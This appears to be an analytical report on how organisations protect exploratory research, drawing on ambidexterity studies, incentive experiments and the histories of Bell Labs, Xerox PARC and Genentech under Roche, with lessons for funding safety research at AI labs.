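In structural ambidexterity, senior executives decide how to balance exploration and exploitation, whereas in contextual ambidexterity the people doing the work decide. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* gives the example of employees who must decide whether to serve current customers and meet a quota or to cultivate new customers with slightly different needs. It describes the two forms as complementary and lists Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Intel among the companies that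 combine them.

The main study is *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (Gibson and Birkinshaw, 2004). They surveyed 4,195 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. Some questions asked whether a unit's management systems worked together toward its goals, which Gibson and Birkinshaw call alignment (unrelated to AI alignment). Others asked whether the systems let people challenge old practices and respond quickly to changes in the market, which they call adaptability. They multiplied the two scores, so a unit had to do well on both to get a high result.

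Units with higher scores performed better. Their managers also tended to set demanding standards and give people support and trust, and the statistical analysis suggested that these conditions improved performance by making the units more ambidextrous.

The comparison is between 41 units, so the sample is smaller than it sounds. The performance measure also came from survey answers. People who like where they work may rate its coherence, adaptability and performance highly, which would make the three ratings correlate even if none of these qualities causes another. Adaptability is also not quite the same as exploration. A unit that responds to customer requests within a week would score well on adaptability but might never start a five-year project.

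### Does doing both improve performance?

Junni and colleagues pooled studies of ambidexterity in *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (2013) and found a positive relationship with performance, though its strength depended heavily on the setting and on the researchers' methods. The relationship was stronger outside manufacturing, when researchers measured everything at one point in time, and when they relied on people's opinions of performance. The last result would be expected if people who like their workplace rate everything about it highly.

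Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, put the corrected correlation in that meta-analysis at 0.06, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences in performance between firms. They suspect that faulty measurement explains much of this weak result. Many researchers subtract a firm's exploitation score from its exploration score and treat a small difference as good balance. On a seven-point scale, this method rates a firm that scores 6 on both the same as a firm that scores 1 on both, though the second does almost no exploration or exploitation.

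Mathias (2014), in *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance*, pooled 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms and found that exploration and exploitation each had strong effects on performance, but ambidexterity had a weaker effect than concentrating on either.

Kerry and DeSimone's own synthesis of 50 studies may explain part of this. They found that exploration and exploitation explain more of the variation in common than either explains alone, and that adding up separate estimates counts 37.6 per cent of the explained variation twice. The two activities overlap so much in the data that it is hard to say which one helps. Perhaps they reinforce each other, as Kerry and DeSimone believe. But firms that are already doing well may simply be able to afford plenty of both, and the studies can't rule this out because most of them measured firms at only one point in time.

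A protection arrangement should be judged by whether it keeps exploration going, not by whether it raises profits. Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019) come closer to testing this in *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, which pooled 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations to examine what helps firms balance exploration and exploitation. Structural separation helped firms of all sizes, especially in high-technology settings, but service firms did better without it. A frontier lab is a high-technology firm that also sells a service, so the findings don't clearly favour separation there.

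### Paying people to try the untried

A separate unit can still give its researchers bad incentives. If its head has to show results every quarter, the unit will exploit known methods too. People who divide their own time between exploring and exploiting have the same problem, because they will think about what the next performance review rewards.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out what pay scheme would get an employee to try something new when the employer sees the results but not the choice of method. The best scheme tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success, and sometimes it even pays for early failure.

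An example simpler than Manso's model shows why. An employee works for two periods and chooses a method in each. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method either always works or never works, and the chance that it always works is 35 per cent. An employee who tries the new method first therefore learns which after one period, and goes back to the familiar method if it failed. The table gives the expected number of paid successes from each plan under three pay schemes.

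| Pay scheme | Use the familiar method | Try the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success pays, and nobody is dismissed | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Every success pays, but a failure in period 1 costs the employee the job | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Only success in period 2 pays, and nobody is dismissed | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The first row also gives the firm's expected number of successes, so the firm should want the employee to try the new method. Paying for every success favors the new method so slightly that a little extra effort or a dislike of risk would lead the employee to stay with the old one. The threat of dismissal makes the old method the better choice for the employee. Paying only for later success makes the new method clearly better, because the employee benefits from what the trial revealed and loses nothing if it fails.

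Early success is also poor evidence that somebody has explored. In the example, people who stick with the familiar method succeed in the first period 50 per cent of the time, while people who try the new one succeed only 35 per cent of the time. A firm that pays for early success is therefore mostly paying people to use the familiar method. In Manso's model, an employee who fails and then succeeds can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. The employer still can't ignore results, because the model also allows the employee to do no work.

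Tolerating failure helps only if people respond to the failure. If the employee in the example stuck with the new method after it had failed, the expected number of successes would drop from 1.03 to 0.70, well below what the familiar method gives. Manso accordingly finds that prompt feedback helps, as does the employer's commitment not to change the terms halfway through.

### Lemonade stands

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that made a fair profit in the business district. The best strategy was to sell outside a school with a different recipe, and participants could find it only by trying things that might lose money.

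One group got a fixed wage, and another got half the stand's profits throughout. The third group got half the profits from the last ten periods only, so they could experiment in the first ten without losing pay. By the final period, about 80 per cent of the third group were selling at the school, compared with about 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent of those sharing profits throughout.

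Ordinary performance pay thus did worse than pay that ignored performance. In further versions of the game, participants explored less when Ederer and Manso threatened to end the session early for anyone with low profits in the first half. Promising a payment to anyone whose session ended early partly reversed this effect.

Ederer and Manso assigned each participant a scheme, so their experiment shows cause and effect, which none of the studies of company structure can do. But the game was short, and every choice produced a profit figure straight away. Someone who tried the school with the wrong recipe could change the recipe in the next period. A researcher may need two years to find out that an idea was wrong, and even then may not know which part was wrong.

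### Biologists with time to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds individual biomedical researchers rather than particular projects. Its appointments last five years and are renewable, the first review tends to be lenient, and researchers who lose their appointment get money to wind down. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, mostly gives grants for projects that applicants describe in advance. Those grants are shorter, and a scientist with few results may well not get another.

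Hughes investigators are among the best biologists in America, so we would learn very little by comparing them with the average grant holder. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on standard federal grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records made them look like plausible Hughes appointees. They compared how each group's output changed over time, so that a permanent difference in talent would not count as an effect of the funding.

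A Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number in the most-cited one per cent by an estimated 96 per cent. Hughes investigators also moved into topics that were new to them more often than the prize winners did.

Hughes investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers with fewer citations, allowing for age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Because the investigators' total output rose by 39 per cent, flops made up about the same share of their papers as before, while the share of papers at the very top for citations rose by about two-fifths. The downside of patient funding therefore looks surprisingly small, but citations may understate it because a project that fails completely often produces no paper to count.

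The main weakness is that a Hughes appointment brings more money and prestige as well as more time, and the study can't separate their effects. The institute may also have chosen people whom its reviewers rightly expected to flourish, for reasons that did not yet show in their publications. Everyone in the comparison had already done outstanding work, so the same freedom might do less for an average scientist, or for a new field in which nobody can yet tell who the outstanding people are.

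### What carries over to safety research

Exploratory safety research usually has no customers, so it lacks the evidence that eventually settles most arguments about a new business. USAToday.com could point to its profits, but a team trying to reconstruct how a neural network reaches its answers has none to show, even if the work is going well. A separate unit protects such a team from the product business's daily demands, but when senior executives divide up computing power, the team has a research plan to set against the product business's revenue figures.

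Some of O'Reilly and Tushman's advice would make this worse. USA Today and Ciba Vision got executives to cooperate by rewarding them for the whole company's performance, which works when the new unit's success will show up in the company's results. Safety research may prevent an accident that nobody will ever know was coming, or may help the whole industry equally, and neither would raise an executive's bonus. A lab that copied the scheme would give every executive a reason to treat exploratory safety research as a cost.

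The advice about shared resources applies better to AI labs. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models and enough computing power to study them, and outsiders often struggle to get either. A lab can give a separate team its own budget and reviewers while letting it use the same models as everyone else. Merging safety and research teams, as OpenAI did, keeps the access but gives up the separate budget and reviewers.

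Patient funding presents a different difficulty, because a lab can't reward long-run success unless someone can recognise it. Tolerating early failure is easy to copy, since a lab need only promise a team several years without a review that could end its work. To judge whether a discovery was important, the Hughes Institute could ask senior biologists, whose field had decades of practice at this. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result brings anyone closer to a safe system. Citations don't settle the question, because more people will read a paper on today's models than one on an approach that few people use.

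If a lab tolerates early failure but doesn't reward eventual success, its researchers are roughly like the participants on a fixed wage, who explored more than those on ordinary performance pay but less than those paid for their final results. So patience alone is probably worthwhile, but a lab should not expect it to produce the results that Azoulay and colleagues found among biologists.

Labs can build substitutes for a market test. For example, they can train a model with a flaw that only a few people know about, then see whether a team's methods find it. The team gets an answer in weeks and learns something specific from a failure. But a lab can only plant flaws it has already thought of, and a team that has to pass such tests every quarter will drift toward methods that catch those flaws. Manso's result suggests running the tests often, so that researchers learn from them, and keeping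 the early scores out of decisions about pay and funding.

Patient funding also depends on the funder keeping its promise. The Hughes Institute is funded by an endowment and has no product team that could ask for the biologists' money. In a company, the executives who promise a safety team five years are usually the same people who will want its computing power in the second year, when a competitor releases a better model.

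## Bell Labs and Xerox PARC: two well-funded central laboratories

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, and Xerox PARC, the copier maker Xerox's laboratory in California, both spent years on work that their parent companies could not yet sell. Both parents were rich enough to let this work continue without interfering, but AT&T got far more use out of its laboratory than Xerox did. The difference came from where the money came from, who could redirect the research, how results reached the parent company and what ended the arrangement.

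### Research paid for out of telephone bills

AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925. AT&T also controlled most local telephone companies in the United States, the long-distance lines and Western Electric, which made nearly all the equipment. Together these companies formed the Bell System.

Each local company paid AT&T a small percentage of its revenue, and about half of that money went to Bell Labs. State regulators approved the charge, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). As a result, a few pennies of every dollar customers spent on toll calls went to research and development, according to the historian Michael Riordan in Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*.

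In 1975 Bell Labs had an income of $656.5 million, not far below the $710 million budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic science across the United States. Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* reports that Western Electric supplied 49 per cent of the Labs' income, for the design of particular products, and AT&T supplied 34 per cent, which covered all the research. Bruce Hannay, the vice-president in charge of research, told the magazine that nobody could sensibly decide which piece of equipment should bear the cost of a basic research programme. Charging the research to the telephone service as a whole avoided that problem, and it also meant that no product manager paid for the research or could cancel it.

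Regulation gave AT&T little reason to cut research at Bell Labs. Regulators let the company charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a set return on its investment, so any savings from cutting approved research would in principle have gone to customers through lower rates. In an ordinary company, managers who cut research can spend the money on products or keep it as profit.

Research was also a small part of Bell Labs. Around 1960, about 500 of the 11,000 staff worked in research (Nelson 1962, *The Link Between Science and Invention*). Most of the other scientists and engineers developed equipment for the telephone system or the military.

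Oliver Buckley, then president of the Labs, wrote in 1949 that a director of research must never direct research. He saw the director's job as building teams and protecting them from "interference or diversion arising from demands of immediate operating needs". In practice this freedom had limits. Hannay said the effort in each field was roughly proportional to its eventual interest to the Bell System, generously interpreted. The Labs paid for some astrophysics but not for experiments in high-energy physics.

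### From a coast-to-coast line to the transistor

The research programme grew out of an engineering problem. In 1907 AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, decided to build a telephone line from New York to San Francisco. The signal faded long before it travelled that far, and nobody at the company knew enough electron physics to amplify it properly. The company hired a physicist, Harold Arnold, in January 1911 and set up its first research branch three months later. Arnold turned an unreliable vacuum tube into a working amplifier, and the line opened in January 1915.

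Vacuum tubes were bulky, fragile and short-lived. Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936, wanted to replace them with an amplifier made from solid material, as Hoddeson describes in *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*. That year Kelly hired William Shockley, a theoretical physicist, who soon joined a small group with permission to work on whatever it liked. Shockley and several colleagues met weekly for more than four years to study the new quantum theory of solids. In 1940 metallurgists at the Labs made a piece of silicon that produced a surprisingly large voltage in ordinary light, and Kelly suspected it could lead to the amplifier he wanted.

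During the war, Bell Labs learned through its radar work to make very pure silicon and germanium, which are semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity less well than metals. Hoddeson dates the approval of a permanent solid-state group to January 1945, while Nelson puts the decision in the summer. The group cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors.

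Shockley calculated that an external electric field should control the current in a semiconductor strongly enough to amplify a signal. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted and sometimes went in the wrong direction. John Bardeen suggested that the material's surface was trapping the electrons. In December 1947, during experiments that followed from this idea, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that switching on one circuit increased the current in the other. This was the first transistor, and it worked on a principle the group had not been looking for. Explaining it led Shockley to a better design, the junction transistor, which the Labs could build reliably by 1951.

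A manager who reviewed the project in the summer of 1947 would have seen a design that missed its prediction by a factor of a thousand. Nelson stresses that nobody could have listed the junction transistor as an option at the start, because the idea emerged only from what the researchers learned when their first design failed. The worked example with approaches A and B leaves out the possibility that the best research approach is one nobody has thought of yet.

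The programme still had practical aims. Kelly had wanted an amplifier for years, and the Labs also expected better versions of several devices already in use. Shockley's group could choose its own methods, but it worked in a subject where almost any advance would help a telephone company.

### A factory waiting for the results

Bell Labs had an unusually direct route from research to use. In 1982 about 30 per cent of its staff worked in laboratories at seven Western Electric plants, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*. In *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, Gertner (2026) argues that this direct route may be the real reason for its success. Researchers knew that a good idea could go into production at Western Electric and from there into the largest telephone network in the world. When Morris Tanenbaum got a new kind of silicon transistor to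 work on 17 March 1955, he wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make".

The link also mattered because development cost more than discovery. Early transistors were handmade, and a slammed door could change their performance. By Nelson's account, the Labs spent more on making them reliable and economical than on the project that invented them. AT&T could justify that expense because it ran the network that would use them.

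The route could be very slow, though. Engineers at the Labs first sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s but began testing one in Chicago only in the late 1970s, partly because of regulation. Butler (2010), who co-wrote a history of Western Electric, replied to Riordan that AT&T often held innovations back because, as a monopoly, it could spread them out to protect its returns. The Labs had an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because it worried that customers might make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. AT&T's managers also saw no value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

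AT&T's handling of the answering machine shows that a company can protect exploratory research for decades and still be reluctant to use what its researchers find. It isn't quite a competency trap, since AT&T understood the invention and chose not to sell it.

### The 1956 decree: free patents for everyone else

In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The case ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

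The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force. To estimate its effect, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matched Bell's older patents with other firms' patents from the same year and technical class that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. It then counted how often other companies' later patents cited each group.

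Over the first five years, citations to the Bell patents were 17 per cent higher than the comparison predicted, or about 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of them. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, while those of large, old companies rose by about 6 per cent.

The gains came only from outside telecommunications, a result that also holds in the version Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020. Within telecommunications, rivals could now use Bell's patents for free but had almost no one to sell to, because the local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones it had not made.

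Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the antitrust suit had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started". So Intel, whose later narrowing of focus Burgelman studied, owed part of its start to research that telephone customers had paid for. Levinthal and March described how firms prefer to wait and copy one another's discoveries, and in this case the law let firms copy for free.

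Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree also shifted Bell Labs' research towards telecommunications, the only business in which AT&T could now use the results. The restriction on what AT&T could sell narrowed the researchers' work even though they still had generous funding and sympathetic managers.

### The 1984 break-up: fewer Bell patents, more from others

In the summer of 1974, William Baker, by then president of Bell Labs, told a Senate subcommittee that dismantling the Bell System would destroy the Labs. The government sued AT&T again that November. AT&T settled in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. It kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

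*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in fields where Bell had been active with patents in closely related fields where it had not. It also estimates how many patents Bell itself would have filed without the break-up, using a weighted mix of other large companies, including IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose earlier filings matched Bell's. The table gives the paper's estimates for 1982 to 1990.

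| What they counted | Change after the break-up |
|---|---|
| US patents in Bell's fields | +19% |
| The same, without Bell's own patents | +21% |
| Patents by Bell's successor companies | −24% |
| Highly cited patents by Bell's successors | +37% |
| Number of specific technologies with new patents, within each field | +7% |

The successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than expected, while the total in Bell's fields rose by about 1,065. Other firms now had customers to sell to, as Western Electric's share of the equipment that the local companies bought fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The monopoly had given Bell's researchers their freedom, but it had also discouraged exploration by others. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the Bell System had tried fewer approaches to telecommunications than a competitive industry would have.

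At least some of the rise in patents probably reflects more innovation, not just a greater willingness to file, because research spending by other telecommunications companies rose too, from about 4 to 6 per cent of their sales.

The estimates are less informative about long-horizon research. Patents are a better measure of inventions than of advances in basic science, and many of Bell's patents from the mid-1980s must have drawn on research that AT&T had funded in the 1970s. The increase in highly cited patents is encouraging, but the data stop in 1990, too early to show the effects of a decade of different priorities.

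### What became of the researchers

Baker's prediction did not come true straight away. The number of researchers at the Bell System's successor companies grew from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 by 2001, according to Michael Noll's figures, cited by the National Research Council.

The kind of work changed sooner. The local companies' payments now went to Bellcore, a laboratory the seven regional firms shared, and Bell Labs depended on a parent that had to compete for long-distance customers. Research and development at the Labs gradually became more product-oriented, according to Thompson's encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*. Ian Ross, president of the Labs in the 1980s, said its ideas were becoming products about 30 per cent faster. Even so, Noll (1991), in *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, called it a "costly development house" whose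 products did not look competitive. He also thought it unfair that AT&T still paid for most of the research in an industry full of its rivals, and proposed a national institute funded by a tax on companies across the industry.

AT&T split again in 1996. Its equipment business became a separate company, Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs. About a quarter of the researchers went to the new AT&T, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*. Lucent's customers were telephone companies, and they stopped buying when the telecommunications boom collapsed. In the 2002 financial year Lucent lost $11.9 billion and cut 30,000 jobs, according to The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. IEEE Spectrum's *Bell Tolls for AT&T* reports that Lucent's spending on research and development fell from $3.5 billion in 2001 to $1.5 billion in 2003. Bell Labs'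 budget for research alone had fallen from $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million, according to a 2003 news article that circulated on the Interesting People mailing list.

Lucent kept research a priority and continued to give Bell Labs roughly 1 per cent of its revenue, which the National Research Council thought might count as best practice for a large equipment maker. A fixed percentage stops other departments from taking the money, but the lab's funding still falls when revenue collapses.

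The deepest cuts therefore came when Bell Labs' parent company was in serious trouble. If commercial success had been crowding out research, they should have come while AT&T or Lucent was thriving. Bell Labs is better evidence that long-term research suffers when a company loses a secure income, which may also partly explain why companies in general have retreated from science.

### Xerox PARC, 4,000 kilometres from headquarters

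Xerox used money from its copier business to open the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. The company had introduced the 914 copier in 1959, leasing it for $95 a month and charging four cents for each copy beyond the first 2,000. Offices made far more copies than expected, and for years Xerox's patents kept most rivals out. Jack Goldman, the company's chief scientist, persuaded it to spend some of the profits on a laboratory that would work out how offices might use computers.

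Xerox had its headquarters in Connecticut and its copier engineers in and around Rochester, New York. PARC was near Stanford University, about 4,000 kilometres from headquarters, and reported to the company's research management, so the copier business could not easily borrow PARC's people or set its priorities. But PARC had no guaranteed source of funding like the telephone levy. Xerox's senior executives could have cut its budget in any year, so PARC was secure only while the company had money and they were willing to spend it on PARC.

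By 1973 researchers at PARC had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show a page much as it would look in print. They also developed Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in the same building. Xerox made more than a thousand Altos for its own offices, some universities and other users, but never turned the machine into a commercial product. In 1981 it launched a descendant, the Star, at $16,595, the same year IBM released a personal computer starting at $1,565. The Star sold poorly. Apple's engineers had visited PARC in 1979, and in 1984 Apple brought similar ideas to a much wider market with the Macintosh.

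Xerox did turn the laser printer into a product. Gary Starkweather started work on it in the late 1960s at a Xerox laboratory near Rochester, where his manager tried to stop him. He moved to PARC in 1971 and finished it there, modifying a Xerox copier so that a laser drew the page. Xerox began selling the 9700 laser printer, which printed two pages a second, in 1977. It was extremely profitable and probably earned the company more than it had spent on PARC.

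Starkweather could only get the work done away from the copier business, but Xerox could sell the result because it was so similar to a copier. It used toner and moved paper in the same way, the same technicians could repair it, and customers could pay by the page. With the Alto, Xerox would have had to learn to manufacture, price, sell and support a different kind of machine.

### Thirty-five companies that left Xerox

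Many of PARC's other ideas left with the people who had worked on them. In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, Chesbrough studied the 35 technology-based organisations that emerged from Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. He found that Xerox had managed the departures deliberately, contrary to the usual story that it carelessly let its technology go. After a hands-off start, it dealt with departures case by case, then set up an internal venture capital operation, and finally kept only the companies that seemed to fit its corporate strategy.

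The ideas that differed most from what Xerox already did would tend to fail that last test. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) found that Xerox evaluated the spin-offs' technical potential through its own business model, while the successful spin-offs came to use substantially different models. 3Com, for example, sold Ethernet equipment for other companies' computers, and Adobe licensed software to other companies' printer makers. Neither business would have looked attractive to a company that made its money on each page. The founders of the ventures that failed did little to search for a better business model.

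In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough argues that companies cannot fully specify in advance what their research will produce, so a spin-off needs room to experiment and adapt. Even after protecting a research programme for ten years, a company may therefore waste the results if it considers only whether they suit its current strategy.

However, the spin-offs do not show how much money Xerox missed. Those that prospered had raised outside venture capital, and investors choose companies that already look promising. The founders of 3Com and Adobe were also free to change their plans in ways that managers inside Xerox might not have allowed. If Xerox had kept all 35, it would also have owned the ones that failed, and some of those that succeeded might have failed under its management.

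PARC lost many of its leading computer scientists after Robert Taylor, who ran their laboratory, resigned in 1983 in a dispute with PARC's management. A number of them followed him to Digital Equipment Corporation. Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary in 2002 so that it could sell research to other companies, and donated it to the nonprofit institute SRI in 2023. Xerox kept what Keypoint Intelligence describes as a preferred research agreement, under which SRI does contract work for Xerox.

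### A route to use, as well as protection

Both companies left their researchers alone for long enough to produce major inventions. That distance was evidently enough to get the research done, but not to get the results used. When Bell's researchers improved an amplifier, AT&T was the first customer, Western Electric could make the device, and both had been working with the Labs from the start. PARC had no equivalent for computers. Somebody at Xerox would have had to create a new business and compete for resources with the copier business, which earned more.

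Bell's route from research to use also made it easier to keep funding the research. Whenever someone questioned the cost, Bell's managers could point to a long list of improvements in the telephone network. PARC could point to the laser printer, but much of its best-known work had made other companies rich.

The team that trains and releases the models is a frontier lab's nearest equivalent to Western Electric. Exploratory safety researchers who never work with that team may discover something that nobody there knows how to apply. If they work for that team, they will soon be doing applied safety research. Bell Labs kept its researchers in regular contact with Western Electric but paid for them from a separate budget. A frontier lab could copy this arrangement without being a monopoly. The secure income would be much harder to copy, because frontier labs have to compete for customers, as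 AT&T did after 1984.

### Laboratories that nobody holds up as models

People who design research laboratories, including the founders of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, look to Bell Labs because it succeeded. PARC is famous for much the same reason, though the success largely belonged to others. These two cases cannot show how often generous funding and freedom lead to success, because people rarely write books about laboratories that had the same advantages but poor results.

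Secure money was not enough to produce research like Bell's. Riordan notes that General Electric and IBM also had lucrative monopolies or near-monopolies and paid for long-range research, but telephone companies in other countries, many of them state monopolies, did not do the kind of work that Bell did on solid-state materials or the mathematics of communication. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Kelly's generation had invested so heavily in the unknown. Part of the answer may be Kelly himself, in which case copying the funding would not reproduce the results.

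Bellcore is a useful comparison because it started with former Bell Labs staff and inherited the local companies' payments. But its owners had initially agreed to fund it for only about five to seven years, and the break-up had barred them from manufacturing telephone equipment. They sold it to SAIC, a technology contractor, in the 1990s, and it had to look for other customers and radically change its research. Its experienced researchers were not enough to make up for losing the link to a factory and the long funding commitment.

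RCA's laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, complicates the contrast most, because RCA had both steady research money and a route to the market, yet still chose badly among the laboratory's ideas. It funded the laboratory largely from patent royalties, which gave researchers a fairly steady income. It also made radios and televisions in its own factories and had a strong record in colour television. In 1968 its researchers unveiled the liquid-crystal display, but RCA soon lost interest, and Japanese companies built the industry. RCA did back the laboratory's video player, which read discs with a needle. It launched the player in 1981, withdrew it in 1984 after videotape had won the market, and lost more than $500 million. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 and gave the laboratory to SRI the following year.

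## Genentech inside Roche: research independence written into a takeover

In 2009 the Swiss drug company Roche paid $47 billion for the 44 per cent of the Californian biotechnology firm Genentech that it did not already own. Roche had held a majority stake since 1990 and had mostly left Genentech alone while the firm developed Herceptin, Avastin and other cancer medicines, according to Xconomy's *Genentech, Roche Find New Balance Three Years Post-Merger* (2012). As sole owner, Roche could have merged the two companies' laboratories, but it promised to keep them separate.

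The merger agreement promised that Genentech's research and early development would be an independent centre, "retaining its talent and approach to discovering and progressing new molecules", in the words quoted in Genentech's own history of the deal. Neither Bell Labs nor PARC had terms like these. But Roche now owned every share, so nobody outside the company had much power to enforce them. Genentech's best protection was probably that its scientists, whom Roche had paid to acquire, could leave.

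### Separate laboratories, shared trials and sales

The independent centre became Genentech Research and Early Development (gRED), and Roche's own laboratories around the world became a parallel unit, pRED. Richard Scheller, who ran gRED, reported directly to Roche's group chief executive, Severin Schwan, according to the Associated Press (2009). From January 2010, Pascal Soriot ran sales, marketing, production and late-stage development worldwide, according to Bionity's *Roche announces new Corporate Executive Committee*. The executive responsible for selling existing medicines therefore had no authority over gRED. Genentech's chief executive reports to the head of Roche's pharmaceutical business, so only gRED has this independence, not Genentech as a whole.

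A new drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests its safety in a few people, phase II looks for signs that it works, and phase III compares it with existing treatment in trials large enough to convince regulators. Xconomy reports that in the original arrangement, each unit developed its own drugs to the end of phase II, then handed them to a single group that ran the phase III trials and sold the resulting drugs.

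This resembles the structural ambidexterity that O'Reilly and Tushman recommend, except that Roche also separated two exploratory units from each other. It could afford to because it did not duplicate phase III trials and sales forces, which cost far more than early research. Handing drugs over at the end of phase II also helped, because the late-stage group then had patient results and did not have to rely on the discoverers' enthusiasm.

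### What came out of gRED

Genentech's research independence faced its first test in November 2010, when Roche announced 4,800 job cuts worldwide. The cuts largely spared Genentech's scientists, but Roche's research site in Nutley, New Jersey, lost 900 jobs, or 38 per cent of its staff. In May 2012 a manager there told Xconomy that the site had found a new identity in basic research, but about a month later Roche decided to close it.

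After the closure, gRED and pRED would have about 2,000 staff each, according to CHEManager (2012). Five of the seven drugs that the brokerage Bernstein ranked as most promising in Roche's pipeline came from Genentech, and some long-serving Roche employees feared a reverse takeover. The agreement may have protected gRED from the cuts, but a company choosing only on recent results would also have spared it.

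Keeping pRED turned out to be valuable. The unit produced Vabysmo, an eye medicine that Scrip's *Roche Opens New Swiss R&D Center* calls the company's newest hit. According to an investor presentation by Roche (2025), analysts on average expected Vabysmo's annual sales to grow by 2.5 billion Swiss francs between 2024 and 2029, more than those of any other Roche medicine then on sale. Roche might have lost Vabysmo if it had put all its research money into the stronger unit in 2012.

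Genentech's laboratories have also remained productive. The same analysts expected drugs then in phase III to bring in 3.1 billion francs in 2029. Three drugs that began at Genentech accounted for 1.9 billion of that: giredestrant for breast cancer, fenebrutinib for multiple sclerosis and divarasib for lung cancer. Roche's scientists discovered all three before the changes of the past three years, so the drugs are evidence for the older arrangement.

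The two units sometimes pursue the same idea. Each developed an antibody that brings a patient's immune cells into contact with cancerous cells carrying a protein called CD20. pRED's became Columvi and gRED's became Lunsumio, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Just how independent is Genentech?*, and Roche sells them for different lymphomas. The units also developed separate Alzheimer's drugs, and Roche abandoned both. Both targeted the same protein, amyloid beta, so they were likely to fail together, which made them a weaker hedge than projects from two teams that disagreed about the science.

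Genentech's record of keeping staff after the takeover is mixed. Roche acknowledges that many influential and admired employees left. But gRED has had only three heads since 2009, and Vishva Dixit, one of its best-known biologists, stayed for 17 years after the deal. Dixit's group went on publishing basic research, including a 2021 paper in *Nature* that identified a protein that ruptures the outer membrane of dying cells. At least some of gRED's scientists therefore remained free to do and publish research with no immediate use.

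Roche reports research spending for its whole pharmaceutical division, not for gRED alone, so outsiders cannot tell how well gRED's budget has held up. The division spent 5.2 billion francs on research and development in the first half of 2025, down from 5.5 billion in the same period of 2023. Sales rose over those two years, and research and development spending fell from about 24 to 22 per cent of sales.

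### The group gets a say earlier

Around 2018 Schwan told analysts that Roche would merge gRED and pRED only "over my dead body". Roche did merge the two companies' partnering teams that year, but left research separate. The larger change followed the arrival of Thomas Schinecker as chief executive in 2023. Too many of Roche's phase III trials were failing, and within six months Schinecker had revised how the company chose its projects, according to Scrip's *Will CEO’s New Strategy Boost Roche’s Phase III Success?*

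There was a good case for more scrutiny. Roche had launched a huge phase III programme for tiragolumab, a cancer drug from gRED, on what Oncology Pipeline describes as relatively little data. Roche has earned nothing from the programme.

Every project now has to meet criteria that Roche calls the Bar. The project must address a clear medical need, act on a biological target that is fundamental to the disease, have the properties of a usable drug, and be meaningfully better than other treatments. It must also have a "path to value", such as the potential for large revenue. The criteria apply in research as well as development, and boards enforce them. Development boards assess the scientific and clinical plans, while business boards advise on commercial prospects. The boards review a drug before phase I and again before phase III.

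Commercial considerations now enter formally before a drug's first human trial, whereas gRED used to take its drugs to the end of phase II before handing them over. gRED can still decide how to look for medicines but has less say over which ones to pursue.

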